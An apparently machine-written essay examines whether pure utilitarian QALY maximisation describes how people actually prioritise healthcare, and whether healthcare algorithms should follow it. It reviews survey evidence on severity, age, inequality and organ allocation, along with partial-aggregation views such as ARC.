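# Pure utilitarian maximisation as a description of human choice and as a target for healthcare AI

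## What a pure utilitarian maximiser would do

Utilitarianism is a moral theory on which the right choice is whichever one does the most good overall. Jeremy Bentham first set it out clearly in 1789, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it over the following century. Economists have contributed throughout, because the theory gives them definite advice to offer a government that must help some people and leave others waiting. No health system can pay for everything its patients need, so somebody has to decide every day who goes first. A utilitarian would estimate how much each option would add to each person's well-being, add up the amounts, and choose the option with the largest total.

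Utilitarian maximisation means choosing the option that produces the largest sum of everyone's well-being, counting each person equally. A pure utilitarian maximiser is a person, institution or machine that follows only this rule.

### The parts of the rule

Philosophers divide the rule into several parts, though not all in the same way. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* uses four principles, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Five parts matter most for choices about health care.

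Consequentialism is the claim that only outcomes matter. Suppose a surgeon has promised a patient the next free slot, and then a sicker patient arrives. A consequentialist would count any distress to the first patient and any loss of trust in the hospital from breaking the promise, but would give the promise itself no weight.

*Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) defines welfarism as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the goodness of the utilities in it, where "utility" means a person's well-being. On this view, a right, a fair procedure or an even spread of benefits matters only so far as it makes somebody's life better. Utilitarians disagree about what well-being is. Bentham thought it was pleasure minus pain. Many later writers think it is getting what one prefers, or would prefer with good information, and others define it by a list of good things such as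 friendship and achievement.

A pure utilitarian maximiser gives a certain amount of well-being the same value whoever enjoys it, so the decision-maker's own child gets no more weight than a stranger's. Bentham's slogan, "Each to count for one and none for more than one", meant that peasants counted as much as lords. As Broome notes, valuing everyone's well-being equally is different from valuing equality in people's well-being. If the largest total comes from making a few people very happy and leaving the rest miserable, the utilitarian has to recommend that.

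What produces this result is the summing. Broome writes it as

G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …

where G is the goodness of an outcome and each g is one person's well-being. Nothing else about the people enters the formula, neither who is at the bottom nor how far apart they are. Economists call this sum-ranking, and Sen's complaint is that under it the smallest gain in the total outweighs even the most blatant inequality. Summing does not follow from welfarism. Someone can hold that only well-being matters and still rank outcomes by leximin, the rule that helps the worst-off person first, then the second worst-off, and so on.

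Some utilitarian economists, including Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou, argued that maximising total well-being favours equality. An extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor raises the total. Broome calls this a bad argument. Each extra pound does less for a given person as that person gets richer, but the conclusion about equality follows only if everybody turns money into well-being at the same rate, which they plainly do not. The argument may still be good enough for tax policy, where nobody can measure the individual rates. It is weaker in medicine, because patients differ a great deal in how much a given treatment helps them, and the differences are often visible.

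Finally, the maximiser takes the largest sum, not merely a large one. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a textbook chapter by Richard Chappell and other defenders of the view, gives the example of Sophie, who can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at an even greater sacrifice. On the strict maximising reading, saving nobody and saving 999 are both wrong. Many utilitarians now find it misleading to call both wrong and prefer to rate acts as better or worse by degree, but they still rank saving 1,000 first, and a maximiser only needs to know which option ranks first. When results are uncertain, the maximiser multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. A 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives (100 expected) therefore beats a 50 per cent chance of saving 150 (75 expected).

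The same chapter treats the rule as a test of which acts are right and advises against using it as an everyday method for deciding. Calculation is slow and prone to error, so people do better by utilitarian standards if they mostly tell the truth and keep their promises without working out the effects each time. The chapter says nobody is known to have defended constant calculation. This caveat matters a good deal for machines, because an algorithm that scores every option and returns the top one calculates constantly.

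### Three claims that sound alike

Utilitarianism does not depend on the psychological claim that people maximise total welfare. Bentham, according to Broome, seems to have believed that people pursue only their own well-being, and he offered his rule mainly as a guide for lawmakers. So a survey in which most people refuse to maximise does not refute utilitarianism, but *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve, 2023) gives two reasons why such a survey can still be relevant. Many philosophers test a principle partly against the judgements people hold confidently after reflection, and revise one or the other when they clash. Health institutions also spend public money on the public's behalf, and a rule that offends the public's sense of justice may be unworkable.

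"Health systems should maximise QALYs" is a policy claim about health. The QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, combines how long people live with how healthy they are. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that economists who use it usually take health itself as the goal, whereas traditional welfare economics starts from people's preferences in general. Curing a parent of small children may add far more to total well-being than curing a recluse with the same disease, because total well-being includes the children's happiness, even though both patients gain the same number of QALYs. A utilitarian could therefore reject QALY maximisation, and someone could accept it as a sensible aim for a health service without being a utilitarian.

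"The agent has a utility function" is a much weaker claim than either. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. A miser who ranks outcomes by his bank balance has one. So does a person who ranks them by how the worst-off patient fares. Neither is adding up anybody's welfare. The word "utility" causes much of the trouble, since the older utilitarians used it for well-being and decision theorists use it for numbers that represent preferences. The economist John Harsanyi argued that the decision theorist's numbers do measure well-being, and Broome describes that step as controversial. (Whether human preferences fit any such function is a further matter, with its own axioms and theorems.)

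### Counting health

Analysts calculate QALYs by multiplying the time a person spends in a health state by that state's weight. Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0. Most conditions fall in between, though some that people rate as worse than death have negative weights. One year in full health is therefore one QALY, as are two years in a condition with a weight of 0.5.

Suppose a patient on the usual treatment would live 10 more years at a weight of 0.6, which is 6 QALYs. On a new drug she would live 12 years at a weight of 0.8, which is 9.6 QALYs, so the drug gains her 3.6. If the drug costs £90,000 more than the usual treatment, the cost per QALY gained is £90,000 ÷ 3.6, or £25,000.

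The weights come from asking people. In a time trade-off, respondents say how many years in full health would be as good as, for instance, ten years with a certain condition. An answer of eight gives a weight of 0.8. In a standard gamble, they say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. These interviews are slow, so many studies instead give patients a short questionnaire and convert the answers using a table of values based on a sample of the general public. Patients and the public do not always rate a condition the same way. Turner and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's observation that people with paraplegia adapt over time, which outsiders tend not to expect.

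The weights also mean that extending the life of someone with a disability gains fewer QALYs than extending the life of someone in full health by the same amount. Critics regard this as discrimination. *The QALY is ableist* describes the usual defence, which is that most people say they would give up some of their lifetime for better health, so it is rational to count a year in poor health for less.

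Measuring every treatment in one unit lets an analyst compare a hepatitis drug with a measles vaccine. The comparison assumes that a QALY has the same value whoever gains it and however they gain it, or, as health economists like to say, that "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY". Under this assumption, according to *QALY maximisation and people's preferences* (2005), a review of the survey literature, the social value of a programme must be a simple product of the gain in quality of life, the gain in length of life and the number of people treated. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe standard cost-effectiveness analysis as utilitarianism with the QALY as its unit of well-being.

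In practice, a health service sets a price limit and rarely compares every possible treatment to pick the best. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on new medicines, used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for most of its history. It moved to £25,000 to £35,000 in 2026, after a government decision. A true maximiser would set the limit by what the same money could achieve elsewhere. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, cite estimates that the NHS produces an extra QALY for about £13,000. At that rate, spending £3 million on a drug at £30,000 per QALY gains 100 QALYs for the people who take it, while other patients lose about 230. NICE will go as high as £300,000 per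 QALY for ultra-rare diseases, which takes even the best-known system built on QALYs further from pure maximisation.

### Asking people how they would choose

A time trade-off shows what people would give up for their own health, but not how they would divide treatment among others. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* repeats an old criticism that economists use values from individual choices to settle social ones. Two other survey methods can come closer to the social question.

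In a person trade-off, respondents judge how many people helped in one way are worth one person helped in another. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe a two-step version. The respondent first chooses between a programme that cures 100 people of a fatal illness and one that cures 100 people of paraplegia, or gives the two equal priority. If she picks the fatal illness, the researcher keeps that group at 100 and asks how large the paraplegia group would have to be for her to find the programmes equally worth choosing. If she answers 400, she values one life saved as much as four cures of paraplegia, and a researcher can compare that ratio with the one the QALY weights imply.

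Some survey respondents refuse to make trade-offs between groups of patients. A respondent may give two groups of 100 equal priority even though she agrees that one condition is much worse (an "equivalence refusal"), or she may say that no number of lesser cures would be enough (an "off-scale refusal"). Either answer could be a considered moral view or a protest at having to choose, and researchers cannot always tell which. Refusal rates also depend on how the question is worded. Laura Damschroder and colleagues, whose work Luptakova and Voorhoeve review, found equivalence refusals from 32 per cent of people in the role of a detached evaluator and 21 per cent in the role of the decision-maker. The share fell to 12 per cent when the researchers reminded people that the other group would go untreated, and rose to 43 per cent when they asked which group benefited more. This difference of about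 30 percentage points is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single survey in this field.

A discrete choice experiment is less direct. Respondents repeatedly choose between made-up options that differ in a few attributes, each set at one of several levels. In *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, the options were treatments for a possibly life-threatening disease and the attributes were the outcomes of treatment. A statistical model then estimates from respondents' choices how much weight they give each attribute. If one attribute is cost, as it can be in the method that *Prioritising health service innovation investments using public preferences* describes, the model also estimates how much people would pay for an improvement in another attribute.

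Behind the model stands random utility theory. *HIV self-testing preferences among adolescent girls and young women*, a study in Uganda, applies it in the standard way, which in symbols is

U = V + ε

Here U is the utility of an option to a person, V is the part that depends on measurable features of the option and the person, and ε covers what the model leaves out. The person picks the option with the highest U. This is a utility function in the technical sense. The young women in Uganda were choosing how to test themselves for HIV, and the model doesn't add one person's welfare to another's. A researcher can use the same method to study choices about other people, but "maximising utility" in the model is no evidence that respondents are utilitarians.

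### Three programmes and one budget

An invented case shows what the rule requires. A health authority has £6 million and can fund one of three programmes, each costing the full amount. The results are certain, the treatments harm nobody, and QALYs stand in for well-being.

| Programme | People helped | Lifetime QALYs per person, without and with help | Gain per person | Total gain | Cost per QALY |
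|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: saves people from early death | 10 | 30 → 50 | 20 | 200 | £30,000 |
| B: relieves a disabling illness | 100 | 60 → 62.5 | 2.5 | 250 | £24,000 |
| C: relieves a trivial ailment | 30,000 | 75 → 75.01 | 0.01 | 300 | £20,000 |

The maximiser funds C. Each patient gains 0.01 of a QALY, which is less than four days of full health, and ten people whom the money could have saved die early. The maximiser counts only gains, so it makes no difference that without help a patient in A ends up with 30 lifetime QALYs and a patient in C with 75. Saving one life in A counts the same as relieving eight patients in B or 2,000 in C. The numbers here are invented, but Luptakova and Voorhoeve reach a comparable rate for an ailment that takes a thousandth of a QALY off every year from the age of twenty to eighty. On the standard method, about a thousand such cases count the same as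 the death of one twenty-year-old.

A pure utilitarian maximiser chooses the option with the largest total benefit, even if another option helps more people. C has the largest total and also helps the most people. If C reached only 24,000 patients, it would still help far more people than A and B together, but its total would drop to 240 and the maximiser would switch to B. The familiar utilitarian slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" obscures this difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it misleading.

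A small measurement error has the same effect. If the true gain in C is 0.008 of a QALY, the total is again 240. Turner and colleagues warn that the standard questionnaires can miss small but clinically meaningful changes, so the third decimal place is uncertain. A utilitarian can fairly answer that this calls for better measurement, and that a committee choosing by instinct doesn't know the true figure either and hasn't recorded its guess.

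### Why the rule attracts people all the same

The case for C is stronger than it looks, even though many people will at first think C is the wrong choice. It begins with impartiality. A utilitarian who left the small gains of C's 30,000 patients out of the sum would be treating some people's well-being as worth less than others'. Sen reports the philosopher Richard Hare's claim that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism, and Harsanyi's charge that any other view discriminates unfairly between one person's needs and another's.

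Harsanyi also had an argument from self-interest, which the three programmes illustrate. Imagine someone who will be one of the 30,110 patients but does not know which, so she cannot favour herself. Her expected gain is 200 ÷ 30,110, or about 0.0066 of a QALY, if the authority funds A, 0.0083 if it funds B and 0.0100 if it funds C. If she wants the most health on average, she votes for C.

But she might not want the most health on average. She has about one chance in 3,000 of being among those who die early, and she may prefer to insure against that. Turner and colleagues note that studies of survival gambles consistently find that people are not risk-neutral. Sen has a more basic doubt, since it is unclear what anyone would choose in such a position and far from obvious that a prudent bet is a sound basis for moral judgement. The utilitarian has a good reply to the point about risk. If losing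 twenty years is worse for a person than the QALY figure suggests, then the figure understates the well-being at stake in A, and A might have the higher total once the figure is corrected. This reply still adds up well-being across people, but it gives up the QALY as the measure of it.

The rule is also explicit, so anyone can check the table, dispute the 0.01 and see how a different value changes the result. Turner and colleagues argue that a consistent and transparent measure can reduce the influence of interest groups and political whims. The recent change at NICE illustrates this. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues attribute the higher limit to pressure from the US government and drug companies during trade talks. Because the NHS counts in QALYs, they could put the resulting loss of health at nearly 120,000 QALYs a year if spending on new medicines in England rises by £1 billion.

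The maximiser also never gives up health it could have produced. An authority that funds A when it could have funded C gives up 100 QALYs that patients would otherwise have had. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues call such losses "diffuse, invisible and politically silent, but no less real". An authority that rejects C has to explain what justifies losing that much health.

The same qualities appeal to people who build machines, because a rule that gives every option a number can be programmed. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and found that researchers discussed utilitarianism much more than principles such as "do no harm". They suggest this may be because utilitarianism is so well known. They add that a designer has to define welfare before a system can promote it. An authority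 considering letting such a system choose between A, B and C would need to know whether the rule describes how people choose and whether a machine should follow it.

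## Who gets the benefit: severity, age and inequality

A pure utilitarian maximiser ignores how badly off each patient would be without treatment, but most people who answer surveys about health care take it into account. In *QALY maximisation and people's preferences*, the economists Paul Dolan, Rebecca Shaw, Aki Tsuchiya and Alan Williams reviewed 64 empirical studies, most of them from the 1990s, and concluded that QALY maximisation is "descriptively flawed".

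In most of the studies that asked, respondents valued a health gain more if the recipient was severely ill, young or responsible for dependants. Many would also give up some total health to narrow the health gap between social classes. A minority wanted to give less to patients who had helped cause their own illness. Respondents also considered a health gain twice as large to be less than twice as valuable.

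Most samples were small, and respondents usually weighed one factor at a time against health, so the reviewers could not tell, for instance, whether severity matters more than age. They also suspected that some answers had little to do with fairness. Later studies are often larger, but that suspicion still applies to many of them.

### Lives or years of life

The biggest recent test concerns age. *Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years* (Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues, 2026) reports a person trade-off with more than 14,000 people in 12 countries, including Britain, the United States, China, Brazil and Uganda. Respondents imagined a life-saving COVID-19 vaccine that could go to only one group. They could save one person aged 55, with roughly 30 years left to live, or some number of people aged 75, with roughly ten years left each. The researchers varied the number of older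 people to estimate how many 75-year-olds respondents would give up to save one 55-year-old.

*Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, an article on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, reports that about two-thirds of respondents chose to save a 55-year-old over a single 75-year-old. On average across countries, respondents valued saving one 55-year-old as much as saving about two and a half 75-year-olds. That number would be three for someone who counted only years of life and one for someone who counted only lives.

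The researchers take this as a sign that the public does not maximise life-years. But discounting could explain why the ratio is 2.5 rather than 3. Economists usually value a future year of life a little less than a year now. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, 30 years of life are worth about 22.4 and ten years about 9.0, a ratio of 2.5. At 3.5 per cent the ratio is 2.2. A respondent who maximised discounted life-years could therefore give the average answer. However, the 55-year-old's last ten years cover the same ages as the 75-year-old's only ten, and the twenty before them would probably be healthier, so the ratio in undiscounted QALYs should be somewhat above three. An average can also hide differences between people who always save the young and people who consider only the number of lives saved.

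The effect of employment is probably the experiment's best evidence against life-year maximisation. In some versions, the researchers also told respondents whether each person had a job. If both people worked, or neither did, respondents valued one 55-year-old as much as just over two 75-year-olds. If only the younger person worked, the figure rose above three. If only the older person worked, many respondents preferred to save the older person, even though this meant saving ten years of life instead of thirty. Although the years at stake were the same throughout, employment changed the figure by about one life, which is twice the gap between 2.5 and 3. The effect also fits *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities* (Robinson, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2021), which found support among 15,536 adults for vaccinating a broad range of key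 workers early, as well as health workers and people at high risk.

Actual COVID vaccination did not pose this dilemma in the United States, Germany or South Korea. *Can AI Do Formal Demography?* (2026) gives the reason. If the vaccine works equally well at every age, and the disease adds the same proportion to everyone's risk of death, a dose given at age x saves on average

θ ρ μ(x) e(x)

years of life. Here θ is the vaccine's efficacy, ρ is the disease's death rate as a fraction of the death rate from all causes, μ(x) is that overall death rate at age x, and e(x) is the number of years a person of that age can expect to live. Older people have fewer years left, but their risk of dying rises with age faster than their remaining years fall. Vaccinating the oldest first therefore saved the most lives and also the most years of life. The survey removed this difference in risk by asking whom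 to save. Donated organs can create the conflict for real, because an organ may outlast an older recipient.

When saving the most lives conflicts with saving the most years of life, a utilitarian has a good case for counting years. Chappell, in *Against "Saving Lives"*, imagines a drug that can save either Alice, who would live another twenty years, or both Brian and Cody, who have cancer and would live only five more years each. Chappell argues that knowing this should lead us to save Alice, even though saving two people sounds better than saving one, because she would lose twice as many years as the other two combined.

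### A fair innings

In 1985, the philosopher John Harris gave a reason to favour the young besides their remaining years. He argued that everyone should have the chance of a "fair innings", meaning a normal span of life, and that a person who dies at 30 has missed out on one in a way that a person who dies at 85 has not. Alan Williams later included quality of life, so that someone who lives long but in constant pain may also fall short. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes Harris's version as giving priority only to people below a threshold, which he put at 70, and treating everyone below it equally. A 20-year-old and a 60-year-old would then have the same claim to a ventilator, whereas a utilitarian would normally save the 20-year-old.

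Studies that simply ask people to compare others of different ages have produced very different results. In work covered by *QALY maximisation and people's preferences*, Maureen Cropper and colleagues found that Americans valued saving one 20-year-old as much as saving seven 60-year-olds. Respondents in a Swedish study valued one 30-year-old as much as thirty-five 70-year-olds, although a 30-year-old has only three or four times as many years left. But in three studies, respondents did not want to discriminate by age at all. In Australia, Erik Nord and colleagues found that 42 per cent would give all ages equal priority when lives were at stake, and 76 per cent would when the treatment improved quality of life.

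A better test keeps the size of the benefit fixed. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) reports a British survey of 2,500 people that did this. Five more years in perfect health counted for 1.37 times as much if they went to someone who would otherwise die at 60 rather than at 80. That preference is modest, and the ratio is far below the Swedish one. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* also reports that people strongly preferred to save younger lives even when everyone had the same number of years left to live.

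People seem to give more weight to health gains for children. Dolan, Edlin and Tsuchiya (2008) analysed nearly 700 interviews in which people chose between two groups of patients as if advising NICE, for *The relative societal value of health gains to different beneficiaries*. Respondents valued a small benefit to children about 80 per cent more than the same benefit to adults.

In *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value*, De Silva, Bailey and colleagues (2025) asked 41 Australians to think aloud while they answered person trade-off questions about treating young people or adults. Participants gave mixed reasons for their answers. Some tried to even out people's opportunities over a lifetime, which is essentially the fair innings argument. Others considered the effect on a patient's family, or on earnings and tax. Parents often stressed treating adults first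 because they look after other people, while adolescents tended to favour the young. Some adults objected to using age at all. Two people can therefore give the same answer to a trade-off question for different reasons, one based on fairness and the other on consequences.

### Severity

*Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?* (Morrell, Wordsworth and colleagues, 2017) reports consistent evidence that people give priority to severe illness, but mixed results for patients near the end of life. One early British study, with fewer than 100 respondents, suggests how large the priority for severe illness could be. Respondents valued raising a patient from 0.2 to 0.4 on the health scale as much as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8, a gain twice as large.

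In later interviews, Dolan and colleagues found a less tidy pattern. If every step on the health scale had equal social value, the bottom quarter would account for 25 per cent of the total value, the second quarter for another 25, and the top half for 50. Respondents' choices implied 27, 35 and 38 per cent. They gave the least weight to improving health that was already fairly good, the most to improvements in the second quarter, and hardly any extra to those in the bottom quarter.

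One reason may be that people want a treatment to leave the patient in a reasonable state. In an Israeli study, respondents chose between curing a paralysed person completely and giving a dying person one month in full health, and 63 per cent chose the paralysed person. When the dying person would get five years instead, only 33 per cent did. *QALY maximisation and people's preferences* reports such thresholds in many of the studies it covers. They are hard to reconcile with any rule that simply gives more weight to whoever is worst off.

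The preference for severely ill patients can also shrink when respondents see its consequences. Peter Ubel repeated an early study by Nord and at first found similar support for these patients. After he spelled out the consequences of the choice, only 6 per cent of respondents gave the resources to the very ill patient. Morrell and colleagues describe a survey of about 4,100 people in Britain who divided resources between two groups. With everything else equal, respondents favoured severely ill patients but split resources evenly between cancer patients and others. When told that the cancer patients would improve only a little and the others considerably, they shifted resources towards the group that would gain more, as a health maximiser would.

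Respondents may not share an idea of what "severe" means. The interviews in *It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is* found three understandings of the word: what the patient feels, an objective medical fact, and something that depends on the situation. Health agencies that give severe illness extra weight are therefore responding to a preference that most surveys find but none has measured very well.

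### Rich and poor

People in the most deprived fifth of English areas can expect almost 12 fewer QALYs over a lifetime than people in the least deprived fifth, according to McNamara and colleagues. A health maximiser would spend money to narrow this gap only where doing so also produced the most health.

Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, asked Americans how much total health they would give up to narrow the health gap between rich and poor. Respondents first learned that the richest fifth could expect 72 years in full health and the poorest fifth 58. They then made seven choices between two government programmes. Programme A always added seven healthy years for the richest fifth and three for the poorest. Programme B always added three for the richest, while its benefit to the poorest fell from eight years in the first choice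 to two in the last. A health maximiser would pick B in the first choice, where B adds 11 years in total and A adds 10, have no preference in the second, where both add 10, and pick A in the other five.

Of the 440 people with usable answers, six (1.4 per cent) did this. A maximiser might also settle the tie by picking either programme, and counting everyone who did that brings the total to 26, or about 6 per cent. Two-thirds of the sample would give up some total health to reduce the gap, compared with about four-fifths in similar surveys in Britain and Japan. The median American gave a health gain for the poorest fifth six to seven times the weight of the same gain for the richest.

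These figures are less decisive than they look, because 65 per cent of the sample gave the same answer to all seven questions. Of these people, 154 chose B every time, even in the last question, where both rich and poor do worse under B than under A. The other 132 chose A every time, even in the first question, where B did more for the poor and produced more health overall. Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge that repeating one answer is also the quickest way to finish. They had already excluded more than half of the original 965 respondents, whose answers fit none of the patterns the method allows. Another American study, which screened respondents much more strictly, also found that the median person gave extra weight to the poor, but it did not find the large groups at the extremes.

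Results also vary among British studies. Of the 15 that McNamara and colleagues found, eight showed an aversion to inequality in lifetime health, two showed none and five were mixed. Weights for the worse-off group ranged from 1, meaning no priority, to infinity. The results depend heavily on the method. Surveys in which people choose repeatedly between programmes, like the American one, tend to produce high weights. But in a postal survey in Leicester, 92 per cent of respondents said that a poor person with a life expectancy of 70 and a rich person with a life expectancy of 85 should have equal priority for treatment. Among members of a citizens' council that advised NICE, 60 per cent wanted to focus resources on the most disadvantaged people and 83 per cent wanted to put resources where they would do the most for the whole population, although the two policies are hard to combine.

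The weights also depend on how the groups are labelled. They are lower when surveys describe the groups only by their health and leave out "rich" and "poor", at around 3 or 3.5 in one of the more egalitarian studies. Dolan and colleagues found a smaller weight still. In their study, a benefit to a group that lives to 75 was worth about 30 per cent more than the same benefit to a group that lives to 82. When an earlier survey described a difference in life expectancy between men and women, the median respondent did not want to favour men, who die younger. People may be reacting partly to poverty itself. *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* cites Spanish evidence that people dislike inequality in income more than inequality in health.

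### Who should get the organ

Transplant services face the same conflict every day, because an organ given to the sickest patient may do less good than it would in someone with a better prognosis. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (Bunnik, 2023) describes an Australian survey in which the public and health professionals seemed to disagree about what to do. Members of the public mostly ranked principles of equity highest, such as priority for the sickest patients and those who had waited longest. Health professionals mostly favoured principles of utility, such as giving the better organs to the patients likely to survive longest.

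Other studies don't support the conclusion that ordinary people care about fairness and experts about total benefit. German patients and their representatives favoured people who were likely to live longer and have a good quality of life after a transplant. Members of the public in a British study thought that saving the most lives mattered more than treating the sickest first, and the researchers concluded that people tend to be utilitarians. German focus groups could not choose between these two aims and wanted a policy that combined them. Bunnik judges the evidence inconclusive and finds little support for a general difference between professionals and the public.

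Surveys about emergencies also give some support to maximisation. *Which factors should be included in triage?*, on pandemic triage in Britain, notes that people in earlier studies often favoured saving the most lives and the most years of life, including in public forums in Maryland and Texas. But about 40 per cent of its British respondents chose to toss a coin between patients who differed in the type or degree of a disability. Ubel and George Loewenstein similarly found that few respondents gave every liver for transplant to the group with the better prognosis, though the number insisting on equal chances fell as the difference in prognosis grew.

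### Could these be the answers of a welfare maximiser?

Utilitarians can accept nearly all of this evidence against QALY maximisation and still defend their theory, because it adds up well-being rather than health. Evidence that people give priority to patients with dependants, for example, counts against maximising health but not against maximising well-being, because curing a parent also benefits the children.

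Much of the employment effect has the same explanation. A worker's wages may support a family and pay for other people's care, and in a pandemic some jobs keep other people alive. The explanation is less convincing where respondents saved a working 75-year-old over a 55-year-old without a job. That choice would maximise welfare only if the older person's work did as much good as twenty years of someone's life, and few people work for long after 75. Some respondents may have guessed that the 55-year-old was too ill to work. Others may have felt that someone who still works at 75 deserves something in return, a reason that isn't part of a sum of well-being. Gavi mentions contribution, need and fairness as possible motives, but the experiment cannot separate them.

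Diminishing returns explain the average of 2.5 older lives for one younger life. If each extra year adds a little less to a life than the one before, thirty years are worth less than three times as much as ten. Diminishing returns may also explain much of the severity evidence, because the first steps out of a very bad condition may improve a life by more than the QALY weights imply. If they do, helping the sickest first would maximise well-being on a more accurate measure. *QALY maximisation and people's preferences* acknowledges that very few studies had properly ruled this out.

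The reviewers suggested first asking each respondent to find two treatments that she thinks benefit the patient equally, one for a very ill person and one for a healthier person, and then asking her which treatment matters more to society. A respondent who still favours the sicker patient is a prioritarian, meaning that she thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Correcting the health scale would not make her choice utilitarian. One study with a fairly similar design found that many people preferred the patients with the most to gain, so for now the severity findings are weak evidence against welfare maximisation.

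The utilitarian can extend this reply to two results about paraplegia. Ubel and colleagues found that people thought it just as important to save the life of someone who already had paraplegia as to save someone who would return to perfect health. Yet they gave lower priority to patients who would become paraplegic after being saved. Both groups of paraplegic patients would gain the same number of QALYs, so a health maximiser would give them equal priority. A welfare maximiser can favour those who already have paraplegia, because someone who has lived with it for years has probably adapted and someone newly injured has not.

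The preference for younger people with the same number of years left is only slightly harder to reconcile with utilitarian maximisation. In the British survey, the five extra years were in perfect health for everyone, so the younger person's years could not be healthier. But a 60-year-old is more likely than an 80-year-old to have a job or to be caring for someone, and the weight of 1.37 is small enough that this difference could explain all of it. Fair innings may be the right explanation, and some of the Australians interviewed clearly reasoned that way, but the weight alone doesn't prove it.

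Diminishing returns are a less plausible explanation for the priority people give to the poor over the rich. They would explain the American median only if a person's 59th healthy year were worth six or seven times as much to her as her 73rd, and hardly anyone would say that about their own life. Diminishing returns would also apply to men and women, and to groups with no label, yet respondents gave those groups much less priority or none. They seem to care that the people with worse health are also poor. A utilitarian could argue that good health is worth more to someone who does physical work, and it may be, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. The size of the weight is unreliable because of how people answered the questions, but these utilitarian arguments probably don't explain away the preference itself.

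So, I think it is fair to say, does the wish to give everyone a chance.

A lottery between a better and a worse outcome always has a lower expected total benefit than choosing the better one, so a maximiser tosses a coin only when the options are exactly equal. Some respondents who toss one may think the predictions are too uncertain to act on, especially when the patients differ only slightly. Uncertainty about the predictions doesn't explain why so few people in the liver study gave every organ to the group with the better prognosis. A utilitarian might answer that sharing organs gives hope to the patients with the worst chances, and that hope is part of well-being, but that hope would have to be worth more than the lives lost by sharing.

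The welfare reply also implies that a health service should treat the employed before the unemployed, because if a patient's job and family count in a survey answer for their effect on total well-being, they should count in a hospital too. Bunnik calls social usefulness a problematic principle for transplants, because all human beings have equal moral worth. In one of the older British surveys, about half of respondents refused to choose between patients by job title. A utilitarian can reply that ranking patients by usefulness would frighten people and destroy trust in doctors, and so lower total welfare in the end. This is quite plausible, but it means that a health service with utilitarian aims may do best to ignore patients' jobs, as a QALY count already does.

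## Whether many small benefits can outweigh one life

Giving extra weight to the worst-off patients does not stop small benefits from adding up. A prioritarian who gives a dying patient's gain triple weight would still let her die to cure enough other people of a trivial ailment, though it would take three times as many of them. For an ailment that deprives each sufferer of a thousandth of a QALY a year, Luptakova and Voorhoeve put the number at 3,000 under weights that a Norwegian committee proposed, compared with 1,000 under ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis. Many people would object to both figures because they think no number of such cures can justify letting someone die.

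Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation* illustrates the objection with two cases. In the first, someone can save one person from death or a thousand people from paraplegia. Saving the thousand seems right, even though death is worse than paraplegia. In the second, someone can save one person from death or spare a large number of people a mild, short migraine. Many people would save the life, however large the number.

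A utilitarian can't accept both that no number of migraines outweighs one death and that enough cases of paralysis do. If a death is as bad as D and a migraine is as bad as m, and m is more than zero, then any number of migraines greater than D ÷ m is worse than the death, though that number may be enormous. Leximin conflicts with the second judgement, because it would save the one life even if that left a million people paralysed. Philosophers call the position that keeps both judgements limited or partial aggregation. On this view, many substantial harms can outweigh one death, but no number of trivial harms can.

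### Counting only claims of a similar size

The version that philosophers discuss most comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, and goes by the name of Aggregate Relevant Claims, or ARC. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to be helped.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
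4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. The decision-maker should satisfy the largest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

The third clause gives some priority to the worse off, as a prioritarian would, and the fifth is ordinary adding up, so only the fourth is new. A migraine still matters under ARC, and a doctor with nothing more urgent to do should treat it, but it is left out of the sum when someone else's life is at stake.

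Voorhoeve doesn't say exactly how strong a claim must be to count. Suppose we measure claims by QALYs gained, and a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as large as the strongest one. In the invented example of the three programmes, each patient in A would gain 20 QALYs, each patient in B 2.5 and each patient in C 0.01. B's claims are an eighth as large as A's, so they count. C's are one two-thousandth as large, so they don't count, even though its 30,000 patients would gain 300 QALYs in total. B is then chosen over A because it would produce 250 QALYs rather than 200. A maximiser would fund C, and someone who always put lives first would fund A.

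That calculation leaves out half of the third clause. Without help, A's patients end up with 30 lifetime QALYs and B's with 60, so A's claims should get some extra weight. If that weight is more than 1.25, A wins, because its weighted total passes 250 and B's claims fall below a tenth of A's. So ARC never selects C here, but the choice between A and B depends on how much priority the worse off should get.

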